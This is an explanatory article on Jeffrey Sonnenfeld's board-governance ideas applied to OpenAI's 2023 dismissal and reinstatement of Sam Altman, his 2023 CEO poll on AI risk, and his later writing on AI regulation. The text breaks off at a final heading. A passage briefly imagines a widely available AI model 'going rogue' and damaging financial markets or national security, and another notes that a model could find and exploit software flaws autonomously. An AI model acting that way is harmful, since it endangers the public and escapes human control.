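# Jeffrey Sonnenfeld on OpenAI's 2023 firing of Sam Altman and the governance of AI companies

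## Who Jeffrey Sonnenfeld is and what happened at OpenAI

Jeffrey Sonnenfeld is a professor at the Yale School of Management who studies chief executives and the boards that hire and fire them. OpenAI is the company that released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. On 17 November 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned to the job five days later. By then, Sonnenfeld had been writing for more than twenty years about why some boards work and others don't, which is largely a question about process. A "governance failure" is a breakdown in how a board is composed, informs itself, makes a decision or carries it out, whether or not the decision is right.

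### A professor close to chief executives

Sonnenfeld taught at Harvard Business School and Emory University before moving to Yale in 1999, where he is senior associate dean for leadership studies. Spark's profile of him for Yale's alumni magazine, *The go-to guy for CEOs*, traces much of his later career to his book *The Hero's Farewell* (1988), a study of how chief executives leave office. The book sold well enough that people urged him to start what he calls "a school for the boss". He did, and it became the Chief Executive Leadership Institute, now at Yale.

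Sonnenfeld interviewed fifty retired chief executives and surveyed three hundred other senior managers for *The Hero's Farewell*, according to the bookseller Wonder Book's description. He sorted departures into four styles, which he later summarised in *The Patterns of Parting Patriarchs*, an article for the business magazine Chief Executive. Monarchs stay until they die in office or an internal revolt forces them out. Generals leave reluctantly and then stage a return, sometimes by exaggerating a crisis. Ambassadors get on well with a successor they have groomed and stay around as mentors. Governors serve a limited term and leave to do something else. The advice for boards depends on the type. Directors dealing with a monarch, for example, must protect the able successors whom the monarch sees as threats.

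None of this quite covers a chief executive whom a board fires on a Friday and takes back the next Wednesday. But the magazine piece shows that Sonnenfeld doesn't automatically side with chief executives. He has no sympathy for several heads of clothing companies who lost their jobs after stormy fights with their boards. He blames years of declining market performance, soaring pay and offensive conduct.

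*Firing Back* (2007), which Sonnenfeld wrote with the management scholar Andrew Ward, sets out a five-step recovery plan for leaders who have lost their jobs. The University of Georgia's *New book offers career recovery plan* lists the first two steps as "Fight, not flight" and "Recruit others into battle". The other three are to rebuild heroic stature, prove one's mettle and rediscover a heroic mission. The reviewer in Business Standard's *The order of the phoenix* found these three less convincing, and thought it hard to see corporate leaders as heroic when even the most acrimonious exits come with large severance payments.

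The institute's main product is the Yale CEO Summit, an off-the-record, invitation-only meeting for chief executives. Spark went to the 150th, in December 2024, where the roughly 200 guests included the heads of IBM and Merck along with officials, economists and journalists. Sonnenfeld ran a seven-hour session, calling on people by name and asking how they had handled particular setbacks. Guests also voted on questions through devices at their seats. The discussion stays private, but Sonnenfeld reports the poll results and the general mood to the press, as he did on CNBC the next day. One such poll, in June 2023, was about the dangers of AI. He publishes about 100 opinion articles a year, alone or with colleagues. A directors' association biography, NACD's *Jeffrey Sonnenfeld*, lists him as a columnist for Fortune, Time and Chief Executive.

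Sonnenfeld's ties to chief executives are relevant to weighing what he writes about a boardroom fight. They tell him things most academics never hear, and his summits depend on their attendance. He informally advises many of them and sits on company boards himself. Past summit guests include Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, which was OpenAI's largest investor and a party to the dispute over Altman. Attending a summit is a weak connection, since thousands of executives have done so. Sonnenfeld has also been willing to embarrass large companies. In 2022, he and his students graded them from A to F on whether they were pulling out of Russia after the invasion of Ukraine.

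The more serious worry is about evidence. In 2013 he and two co-authors published a Harvard Business Review article on what keeps boards from being effective. Korn Ferry's *What CEOs Really Think of Their Boards* explains that they got their answers by asking dozens of well-regarded chief executives in their own networks. This is a good way to learn how boards look to chief executives, but a poor way to learn whether a chief executive has been keeping things from the board.

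### What Sonnenfeld expects of a board

Sonnenfeld (2002) gave his fullest account of good directors in *What Makes Great Boards Great*, written after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001. He started from the fact that the boards of Enron, Tyco and WorldCom had followed most of the accepted rules. Their members came to meetings and owned stock, and the boards had audit committees and ethics codes.

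He then examined the standard remedies one at a time, mostly by comparing companies at the top and bottom of Fortune's 2001 list of most-admired firms. Directors' attendance did not differ between the two groups. Several directors of General Electric, the most admired company, held less than $100,000 of its stock, while every director at the least-admired companies had a substantial stake. Neither independence nor expertise separated the groups. Enron's board had only two insiders, and its directors included an accounting professor who had been a dean at Stanford and a former head of the federal agency that regulates futures trading. Nearly all companies had audit committees, and Enron's had willingly agreed to suspend the conflict-of-interest guidelines.

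"The key isn't structural, it's social," Sonnenfeld concluded. He gave five pieces of advice for building an effective board:

- "Create a climate of trust and candor." Chief executives should share difficult information in time for directors to digest it, and directors should insist on getting it.
- "Foster a culture of open dissent." Boards should not punish mavericks, and should press silent members for their views.
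- "Utilize a fluid portfolio of roles." A director who always plays the peacemaker should sometimes have to argue the other side.
- "Ensure individual accountability." Each director should have tasks, such as visiting stores or meeting suppliers, and report back to the others.
- "Evaluate the board's performance." In a 2001 survey of 200 chief executives who served as outside directors, 63 percent said those boards had never had an evaluation.

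The first two matter most. Sonnenfeld describes a cycle in which directors who respect one another come to trust one another, and so share difficult information. Once they all have roughly the same facts, they can challenge each other's conclusions coherently. The cycle can break at any point, commonly because the board splits into factions or the chief executive withholds information. His example of the latter is Enron, where the chief executive, who was also chairman, never told the board that an employee, Sherron Watkins, had raised major questions about the accounts.

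A third sign of trouble is the "back channel", in which directors deal privately with managers below the chief executive. Sonnenfeld says the chief executive may have withheld information from the board, or the directors may be excessively political and pursuing hidden agendas. OpenAI's directors said that Altman had not been "consistently candid", which raises the question of which explanation fits OpenAI.

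Sonnenfeld reports that a lone objector at Medtronic, a medical device maker, talked the board out of an acquisition it was close to approving unanimously. He also cites research by Kathleen Eisenhardt and L.J. Bourgeois that found the highest-performing companies have very contentious boards. He adds that directors at those companies scoff at sending managers out of the room, because they see no point in criticising people who aren't there to answer.

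Sonnenfeld argues more convincingly against the usual measures of a good board than for his own. He makes a decent case that attendance, stock ownership and committees don't distinguish good boards from bad ones, although the magazine ranking of admired companies he uses measures reputation as much as anything else. He never tests his own criteria in the same way. Apart from the research on dissent, he supports them with stories about companies that did well, such as UPS and Home Depot. His criteria apply easily to an organisation like OpenAI because none of them requires shareholders. But they are hard to check from outside, since there is much less public evidence of trust than of how many directors are independent.

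Sonnenfeld raised the same doubts about structure during a dispute in May 2013. The bank JPMorgan Chase had suffered large trading losses the year before, and its shareholders were about to vote on whether Jamie Dimon should remain both chairman and chief executive. In a New York Times op-ed, "The Jamie Dimon Witch Hunt", Sonnenfeld argued that splitting the two jobs was "no panacea that ensures good economic results or good governance". Dimon had taken part in Sonnenfeld's institute. Two JPMorgan directors cited the op-ed in a letter to shareholders defending Dimon's dual role.

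Bloxham (2013), in *J.P. Morgan's doubtful Dimon defense*, questioned the research behind it. The paper that Sonnenfeld and the directors relied on had found that separation hurt successful companies, but the finding rested on 29 cases from 2003 to 2005, and one of its authors told Bloxham that the matter was "not settled analysis". Bloxham also cited against Sonnenfeld his own recent comment to Fortune that chief executives were "managing boards" by overwhelming directors with data, which seems to support having someone other than the chief executive control what the board sees.

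James O'Toole, a business ethicist at the University of Southern California, made the better objection in strategy+business' *Jamie Dimon’s Dual Role and the Threat of Absolute Power*. He granted that leadership structure doesn't correlate with performance, but replied that no other single factor does either. A separate chair is like a car's emergency brake, which most drivers never need and which may not work, but going without one is still risky. This seems right, and it limits what Sonnenfeld's argument can show, because a rule can be useful without guaranteeing anything. OpenAI did have a separate chair in 2023, but the chair, Greg Brockman, was also the company's president, so the split did not put an outsider at the head of the board.

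### Who controlled OpenAI in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. By 2019 its leaders had decided they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and they wanted to raise it from investors without giving up control. To do this, OpenAI (2019) announced a hybrid structure, in which a body with a public mission controls or constrains a profit-seeking company.

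The board of OpenAI's nonprofit governed the whole organization, including what OpenAI called a "capped-profit" company, which employed most of the staff and took the investors' money. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and any returns beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later rounds.

OpenAI's directors owed their duty to its mission. A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest, and directors of an ordinary company owe theirs to the company and its shareholders. OpenAI's charter instead says, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial interest in the capped-profit company, and those who did could not vote on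 decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. By 2023, the independent directors held no equity and Altman held none directly, according to OpenAI's own description, which Startup Report's *[AI] OpenAI 지배구조와 시사점* reproduces in Korean.

The board also had the unusual power to decide when OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's licences covered only technology short of AGI, as OpenAI said in a statement quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft should it be attained*. Directors who owed Microsoft no duty could therefore decide which technology its licences covered.

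Microsoft had nonetheless invested about $13 billion, according to *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission from* (Confino, 2023). The money bought an interest in the capped-profit company, but the board belonged to the nonprofit above it, which had no shareholders, so investors could not vote to appoint or remove directors. Karen Brenner of New York University told Confino that it was unusual for people who supply so much capital to have no voice in how it is used, though they still "have a lot to say because they provide the capital". Microsoft also supplied the computers that OpenAI ran on, so it had a great deal of practical power over the board despite having almost no legal power.

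The nonprofit law scholars Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz worry about the opposite danger. In *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, they warn that the commercial companies could put their own profits ahead of the nonprofit's purpose, and they want some government authority to watch for this.

OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of the board remove a director by written consent, with no warning and no formal meeting. In November 2023 that took four votes, because several departures had left the board with six members: Altman, Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

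That arrangement ended in October 2025, when the commercial arm became a public benefit corporation with conventional stock, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The nonprofit still appoints the corporation's directors.

### 17 to 22 November 2023

- **17 November, Friday.** The board dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Nadella learned of it about a minute before the public did. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and Brockman resigned as president.
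- **18 November.** Investors pressed for Altman's return, and the board discussed it.
- **19 November.** Altman and Brockman negotiated at OpenAI's headquarters. The board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a founder of the streaming site Twitch, as chief executive.
- **20 November.** Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and Brockman. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 750 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated the two men. Sutskever was among the signatories.
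- **21 November.** News broke of a deal for Altman's return under a new board of Bret Taylor, Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo.
- **22 November, Wednesday.** Altman returned as chief executive, without a seat on the board.

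## Sonnenfeld's 2023 survey of chief executives and views on AI risk

Five months before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Sonnenfeld asked a group of chief executives whether AI could destroy humanity, and their answers made headlines. In an op-ed two weeks later, he complained about those headlines, questioned Altman's motives for warning about AI, and criticised the idea that AI companies could regulate themselves.

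### The June 2023 poll

The Yale CEO Summit met online on Monday 12 June 2023. Chief Executive's *At Yale CEO Event Honoring Steven Spielberg, Little Consensus On AI Future* reported an audience of more than 250 leaders from business, government, media, universities and entertainment. Sonnenfeld counted 200 chief executives there, and 119 answered his poll. Altman also took part, according to *Yale CEO Summit June 2023* (2023), a blog post based on the event's executive summary and written by a guest at earlier summits.

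Sonnenfeld gave the results to CNN first. Egan reported in *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity* that 8 percent of the chief executives thought AI could do this within five years and another 34 percent within ten, about 50 people in total. The remaining 58 percent said it could never happen and that they were "not worried".

Sonnenfeld and his coauthors published more of the results in two Fortune articles that month, *Speculative headlines about artificial intelligence are missing the point* (Sonnenfeld and Tian, 2023) and *True believers, profiteers, and curious creators* (Sonnenfeld, Romer and colleagues, 2023).

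| Question | Answers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| When could AI destroy humanity? | Within five years 8%, within ten 34%, never 58% | Egan |
| Is the potential catastrophe overstated? | Yes 42%, no 58% | Egan |
| Is the potential opportunity overstated? | Yes 13%, no 87% | Egan |
| Which field will AI transform most? | Healthcare 48%, professional services and IT 35%, media and digital 11% | Egan |
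| What could AI transform most in your own business? | Customer service 31%, staffing and workforce 25% | Sonnenfeld and Tian |
| Is your business underinvesting in AI? | Yes 71% | Sonnenfeld and colleagues |
| Will generative AI be more transformative than the internet, the car, the airplane or refrigeration? | A majority said no | Sonnenfeld and colleagues |

### What the 42 percent figure can show

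Journalists worded the main result differently. Egan wrote that AI "has the potential to" destroy humanity in these executives' view, Chief Executive wrote that 42 percent "expected it might", and Futurism wrote that they "believe artificial intelligence might destroy humanity". Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can agree that AI has the potential to destroy humanity, but wouldn't say they expect it. Egan's wording is safer because Sonnenfeld later said that AI "could potentially" do this. None of these accounts gives a probability, so the poll can't distinguish mildly uneasy executives from frightened ones.

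The survey's answer choices, as Egan reports them, also had a gap between ten years and never, so a chief executive who thought AI might destroy humanity in thirty years had no good option.

The two outlets also contradict each other on the question about catastrophe. Egan reported that 42 percent thought the potential catastrophe was overstated, while Chief Executive reported that 42 percent thought AI could have catastrophic implications. Egan is probably right, since the question about opportunity also asked whether it was "overstated" and the two questions appear to be a pair. If so, most respondents thought the danger was not overstated, although 58 percent said AI could never destroy humanity. If the same people answered both questions, at least 16 percent held both views. They may have had in mind a catastrophe well short of extinction.

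Sonnenfeld chose the guests, and about 60 percent of the chief executives he counted answered the poll. The 119 respondents were not a random sample, so the usual margin of error for a group that size, around nine percentage points, doesn't apply. Nobody can tell whether the executives who skipped the poll thought differently. Other surveys of chief executives have similar problems. *What CEOs really think about A.I* (Lambert, 2023) reported that Fortune and the consultancy Deloitte got answers from 143 chief executives in the same month. That survey at least started from fixed lists of large companies, though Fortune added some members of its own network. Chief Executive's *At CEO Forum In Washington, Little Support For Trump Economic Policies* describes the polls at a later Yale event as informal and anonymous, which seems a fair description of the method. Anonymity probably makes the answers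 franker.

These respondents ran companies such as Walmart, Coca-Cola, Xerox and Zoom. They know what their own businesses spend on AI, which makes the 71 percent figure the most informative in the poll, but they have no special knowledge of whether AI could kill everyone. The two results do not conflict, because a retailer that automates its customer service adds very little to any danger to humanity.

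### Sonnenfeld's complaint about the coverage

"It's pretty dark and alarming," Sonnenfeld told Egan about the findings. His tone had changed a week later, when he and Tian wrote that it was time to move past the "optimistic hype" of AI's cheerleaders and the "alarmist fatalism" of its critics, and to look at what companies were doing. They quoted executives on pricing insurance, screening drug molecules and forecasting demand. They included some of the poll results but left out the question about destroying humanity.

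On 28 June Sonnenfeld and his co-authors complained that much of the coverage had "seized upon these alarmist concerns" when the chief executives held "a wide variety of nuanced viewpoints". The complaint is only half fair, because Sonnenfeld had given CNN the figure as an exclusive and supplied the most alarming quotation himself. Egan's story also included the 58 percent, the enthusiasm about opportunities and Sonnenfeld's remark that the various camps were "all talking past each other". The complaint fits the headlines better than the articles. For example, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reported the full split, but few people who saw only the headline would have guessed that a majority said never.

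### Five schools of thought

Sonnenfeld wrote the 28 June op-ed with the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Paul Romer of Boston College, a 2018 Nobel laureate, and with Steven Tian, research director at Sonnenfeld's institute. The classification is probably Sonnenfeld's, since he had already described the same five camps to Egan, but the objections appeared under all four names.

"Euphoric true believers" have often worked on AI for decades and expect it to do enormous good. The examples are Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous", and the investor Marc Andreessen. Sonnenfeld and his co-authors reply that these believers overestimate their own technology and dismiss its dangers. They point out that most of the polled executives didn't think generative AI would outdo the internet or the car, and that enthusiasts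 had recently said similar things about cryptocurrencies. But a poll of executives is weak evidence about a technology, and the op-ed leaves out LeCun's argument. Taylor reported that LeCun thought machines would not outsmart people for many years, and that engineers would make AI safe much as they had made jet engines safe. "If you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it," he said. That last step is doubtful because it assumes that developers will notice the danger in time and then stop, whatever their competitors do.

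The "commercial profiteers" are making money from the boom that followed ChatGPT. Investors put more money into generative AI startups in the first five months of 2023 than in all previous years combined, and some students raised millions of dollars with only concept sheets. The authors worry that this hype crowds out better companies, but they concede that not all spending on AI is excessive, citing the 71 percent figure.

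Sonnenfeld and his co-authors had more sympathy for "curious creators", who look for practical uses of AI inside companies, but objected that they resemble Robert Oppenheimer before the atomic bomb, absorbed in solving the problem and naive about the consequences. Sonnenfeld and his co-authors also expected progress in AI to slow down, as it had with self-driving cars, and doubted that AI could make the bold leaps of scientists and entrepreneurs. That forecast has held up poorly, and by May 2026 Sonnenfeld himself was writing about a model with "superhuman coding and reasoning".

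"Alarmist activists" warn of serious harm and often want strict limits on AI. This varied group includes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who warned of an "existential threat", and the investor Roger McNamee, who told the summit about privacy, disinformation, monopoly and the poor economics of AI companies. It also includes Altman, who had just signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

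The authors found it hard to tell whether alarmists inside the industry were sincere or had "other motives". They wrote that talk of extinction attracts attention and brings in investment by making the technology sound powerful. Altman, they noted, had been very effective at generating public interest, most obviously by giving ChatGPT away at a huge loss. They also questioned whether these alarmists' actions matched their words, given his "nonchalant explanation" of a security breach at OpenAI.

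This comes close to accusing Altman of bad faith, and the evidence is thin. A warning that helps a company raise money may still be sincere, and even an insincere one may be correct. The suspicion fits Hinton poorly, because he left Google so that he could speak openly about the risks. Still, it shows that Sonnenfeld had doubts in June 2023 about how Altman spoke to the public. Those doubts are separate from the later complaint by OpenAI's directors that Altman was not candid with them.

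"Global governistas" want international rules, because limits in one country would leave hostile states free to go ahead. The op-ed places several members of Congress in this group, along with the economist Lawrence Summers, who joined OpenAI's board that November. Summers and the biographer Walter Isaacson worried mainly that society was unprepared for the disruption of professional work. According to the op-ed, such governistas regard talk of human extinction as absurd and a distraction from real social harms.

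In this part, Sonnenfeld and his co-authors objected most sharply to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had argued that governments lacked the expertise to regulate AI and should let the companies regulate themselves. They compared this to earlier regulation of railways, telephones and airlines, which often favoured the established giants and kept new rivals out. The comparison is slightly off because their examples, such as the Interstate Commerce Commission, were government agencies, so they show companies capturing a regulator rather than regulating themselves. That is a reason to design public regulation carefully, and it counts only indirectly against Schmidt.

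They were warmer about a model that some governistas took from aviation. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration writes flight safety rules and the National Transportation Safety Board establishes the facts. Rule-writers have to compromise, whereas fact-finders should be "relentless and uncompromising". According to the op-ed, fact-finding might matter even more than rule-setting for AI, because AI can so easily spread unreliable information. Separating the two jobs is the most useful idea in the op-ed, since an agency that investigates accidents under its own rules may have to find fault with itself.

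They concluded that the five schools' messages reveal more about the experts' biases than about AI. That may be right, but explaining why people hold a view doesn't show whether it is true, and the authors never said how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

### Later summits and articles

The 2024 summit was mostly about business. Sonnenfeld and Tian (2024), in *200 top CEOs reveal how AI is already transforming their sectors*, described uses ranging from frying tortilla chips to drug discovery. But security officials also raised dangers. Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, wanted developers to test AI systems and keep humans involved before anyone connected them to water supplies, pipelines or railways. Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency, thought AI-enabled defences were gaining an advantage over attackers.

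*Dizzying deal delirium* (Sonnenfeld and Henriques, 2025) reported that in a June 2025 poll of Sonnenfeld's guests, 60 percent did not think hype had led to overinvestment in AI, while 40 percent were concerned. This does not show a change since 2023, when 71 percent said they were underinvesting, because the earlier question was about the executives' own companies and the later one was about the whole market. Neither result shows whether fear of extinction has risen or fallen.

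Sonnenfeld's own language about risk did change. He and Stephen Henriques, a researcher at his institute, described three ways the AI boom might collapse, one of them a failure of governance. They compared the uneven governance and little oversight of AI companies to those of cryptocurrency exchanges in the early 2020s. They cited an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly", and this time did not question an executive's motives. They wrote that it was easy to imagine a widely available model "going rogue" and damaging financial markets or national security systems, which would require a national moratorium on comparable models until the damage was contained. In 2023 he and his co-authors had presented such fears mainly as other people's views.

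Anthropic's Mythos Preview made the worry more specific in April 2026. The company withheld this model from general release because it could find and exploit software flaws on its own, and gave restricted access to a federal agency and a group of large companies so that they could fix the flaws first. Sonnenfeld, Henriques and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropic’s most powerful AI model just exposed a crisis in corporate governance*, wrote that Mythos showed an "urgent need for robust AI governance". Despite the title, the article is about companies that use AI agents, and it expressly sets aside the oversight of those that develop frontier models. Its authors offer managers eight things to consider. Transparency, accountability, bias and data privacy matter most before a company deploys an agent. Afterwards, managers should look at:

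- whether they can reverse the agent's errors
- how many people an error affects
- how much regulation already exists
- how easily they can break the work into steps that someone can audit

Companies outside the article's industry examples should give most weight to whether an error can be reversed and how far its effects reach. A hospital, for instance, may not be able to undo a wrong diagnosis the way a shop can refund a wrong purchase. This advice is sensible for a bank or a retailer, but it does not guide the directors of a company like OpenAI. Fortune's list of his work includes other articles in the same series, which cover entry-level jobs, data and customers.

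His fullest statement on regulation came two weeks later. Sonnenfeld, Marcus and Henriques (2026), in *The U.S. has 1,200 AI bills and no good test*, proposed judging any AI law in three stages. Legislators should first replace "AI" with "software" in the bill and ask whether existing law already covers the harm. If it does, official guidance is enough; otherwise, they should weigh the bill's effects on harm, national security, innovation and competition. Finally, they should check that the bill targets whoever can prevent the harm, that unregulated substitutes won't defeat it, that they can revise it, and that an agency can enforce it.

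The authors concluded that the government should not require developers to get approval before releasing frontier models, at least in the form then under discussion. They argued that most harm comes from how people deploy AI and that users could switch to open-source models. They also argued that no agency had the capacity to do the evaluations, and that the cost would protect the four or five companies able to bear it. They did support narrow testing of whether models have dangerous cyber capabilities or could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, had himself proposed a pre-release vetting system to the Senate in 2023, and the authors allowed that "a better version" of mandatory approval might be possible.

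The argument about deployment is weakest for these dangerous capabilities. The most important decision about Mythos was Anthropic's choice not to release it, which only the developer could make. The fear of protecting incumbents, however, has continued since 2023.

Sonnenfeld's views have changed most on voluntary action. In 2023 he and his co-authors treated self-regulation as an invitation to industry capture. In 2026 he and his new co-authors held up Anthropic's handling of Mythos as a model, partly because it needed no new legal powers, and praised a federal programme in which developers agree to have their models tested. Government evaluators bring some outside scrutiny, which pure self-regulation lacks. But they need the developer's consent, which a company with something to hide has the most reason to refuse, so they fall far short of the relentless fact-finders described in the earlier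 op-ed.

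## The firing as a governance failure, and what later accounts show

Sonnenfeld returned to the subject of Altman's firing in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Huang resigned on 11 November after admitting an affair with a woman suspected of being a Chinese spy, and that the directors voted unanimously to rehire him less than two weeks later.

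Before that vote, Sonnenfeld, Henriques and colleagues argued in *What a tiny chorus of the 'Bring Back Jensen' tech bros gets wrong* (2026) that "a Sam Altman-style comeback" made no sense for Huang, although they said they had been "supportive of Altman's comeback" in 2023. After the vote, Sonnenfeld, Henriques and Tian wrote in *Nvidia's board ousted Jensen Huang for a "lack of candor"* (2026) that an "employee uprising" had restored Altman and driven out most of the board. They distinguished Altman's case and Steve Jobs's return to Apple from departures over "misconduct or dishonesty", such as Mark Hurd's from HP over expense reports that concealed a relationship.

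That distinction is hard to apply to OpenAI. The directors dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid", and Nvidia's chairman made nearly the same charge against Huang, telling employees he had shown a "lack of candor". Sonnenfeld also criticised Nvidia's directors for taking Huang back before their investigators had finished, yet OpenAI took Altman back before any investigators had started. In Sonnenfeld's defence, the allegations against Huang were graver and far more public, while OpenAI's directors gave no examples at all. If that is the difference, the case for Altman's return depended partly on information the directors had withheld, much of which has since come out.

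In *Nvidia's tutorial on genuine good governance* (2026), Sonnenfeld, Tian and Henriques blamed Nvidia's troubles on its chief executive's poor judgement and on the "faulty character and faulty process" of its board. They mocked experts who proposed structural remedies such as an independent chair. Sonnenfeld had set out the same view of boards in 2002. Applying his criteria from that year to OpenAI leads to a more detailed criticism of the firing, but the application is not his and he might disagree with parts of it.

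### Four votes out of six

Four directors voted against Altman: Sutskever, his chief scientist, and the three outsiders. D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, and Toner worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. McCauley was a scientist at the research organisation RAND and had run a company that made city models, according to CNBC's *Sam Altman's back*. Wade and Bach (2023), writing for the Swiss business school IMD, saw "desperate amateurishness" in the whole affair.

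Sonnenfeld's criteria support this complaint less than one might expect, because he found that expertise didn't distinguish admired companies from the others. Sutskever, however, said in a sworn deposition for Musk v. OpenAI, co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, that the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced. Experience may well matter more in a crisis than in an ordinary year, which a comparison of admired companies wouldn't show.

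The board was also split into factions, which Sonnenfeld does warn about. In October 2023, Toner co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with that of its rival Anthropic. She later said on a podcast, *The TED AI Show*, that Altman had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. Her seat mattered because the majority against him was so thin:

| Situation | Directors | Votes needed | Votes to dismiss | Altman |
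|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 6 | 4 | 4 | Goes |
| One of the four changes sides | 6 | 4 | 3 | Stays |
| One of the four leaves and the seat stays empty | 5 | 3 | 3 | Goes |
| One of the four leaves and an Altman ally takes the seat | 6 | 4 | 3 | Stays |
| Same four votes on the nine-member board of early 2023 | 9 | 5 | 4 | Stays |

Removing Toner would not have saved Altman unless he also filled her seat or won over another director. He would have needed four votes to remove her: his own, Brockman's and two from the other three directors.

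The majority was more secure after the firing. With Altman and Brockman off the board, there were only four directors, so the three outsiders could still outvote Sutskever when he changed his mind on 20 November. They gave way because of pressure from outside the boardroom.

### What the directors knew

The board announced that a "deliberative review process" had found that Altman was not consistently candid, and that this hindered its ability to do its job. Axios' *AI's destiny* (2024) noted four months later that the directors had never explained why or how they lost trust in him.

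Toner gave examples on the podcast in May 2024. She said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he gave them inaccurate information about safety processes. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises one case reported by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal. In winter 2022, Altman told directors that a joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, but Toner later found that it had approved only one.

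According to a Verge article reposted as techyes' *Musk v altman proved that ai is led by the wrong people*, Sutskever had also written a 52-page memo alleging "a consistent pattern of lying", after working towards Altman's removal for more than a year. He testified that he sent it to the three outside directors and that many of its screenshots came from Murati. In an article for The Economist quoted by BGR, Toner and McCauley wrote that senior leaders had described conduct by Altman that "can be characterized as psychological abuse".

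Some of the doubts were much older. The reposted article quotes an early email in which Sutskever and Brockman told Altman, "We haven't been able to fully trust your judgements". Brockman nonetheless resigned in protest at the firing. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which draws on interviews with about 260 people, reports that some colleagues thought Microsoft's 2019 deal gave it more access to OpenAI's technology than Altman had told them. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), from the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志, recounts this. Tech Brew reported that The New Yorker later based an investigation on Sutskever's memos and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI before running Anthropic.

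Altman rejected this account when he testified at the Musk trial in May 2026, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*. The week before, Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reported that former directors had testified under oath and criticised his honesty and integrity. Musk lost and promised to appeal, according to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026). But the case was about Musk's claims against OpenAI, so the verdict doesn't establish whether the board had good reason to fire Altman.

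In December 2023, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the firing. Its lawyers interviewed directors, executives and other witnesses and reviewed 30,000 documents, according to The Letter Two's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Resumes Board Role Amid New Appointments, Probe Conclusion* (2024). According to OpenAI's public summary in March 2024, the lawyers found that the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

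This clears Altman less than it seems to. Very little obliges a board to fire its chief executive, so the finding doesn't settle whether a sensible board could have chosen to. The law firm was also working for a company that had already taken Altman back, and the company published a summary instead of the full report. The review is evidence against the popular theory that the directors fired Altman to stop a dangerous product. It fits better with Toner's complaint if her point was that the board couldn't rely on what Altman told it about safety or anything else.

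Sonnenfeld's warning about back channels applies here. There is more evidence that Altman was withholding information than that the directors had hidden agendas. Several people who worked with him at different times made similar complaints, some in writing before the firing. But hidden agendas can't be ruled out, because Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for a long time. He also conceded in his deposition that he had believed much of what Murati gave him without checking it with the other people involved.

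The outside directors could also have checked more for themselves. Sonnenfeld wants each director to have tasks, such as visiting a retailer's stores. The nearest equivalent at OpenAI was to use its models, and an hour with GPT-4 would have given the directors information that didn't depend on anyone's candour. Nathan Labenz, an outside tester of GPT-4, wrote in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that the board hadn't tried the model before its early release and didn't know how users could get around its safeguards.

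### No chance to answer

Altman was in a Las Vegas hotel, about to go to a Formula 1 race, when Sutskever told him on a video call that he was fired and that an announcement was coming. Altman asked how he could help, according to Hao's account. WilmerHale found that the board had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond, which by Sonnenfeld's standards is the clearest failure in the episode.

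The directors did have a serious reason for secrecy. Toner said on the podcast that Altman would have done everything he could to undermine the board if he had suspected anything. Sutskever testified that he kept the memo from Altman for much the same reason. The directors had no vote to spare, so Altman could have stopped the firing by winning over just one of them.

This argument supports surprising Altman but does little to justify skipping the inquiry. The four directors could have removed him and Brockman from the board, suspended him on full pay and then hired investigators, leaving him with no vote and nobody on the board to organise for him. He might well have campaigned against them anyway, and staff might have revolted over a suspension too. But the directors could have told employees that an inquiry was under way and that Altman would have a chance to respond. Instead they had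 to defend a final decision without giving evidence for it.

### One minute's notice

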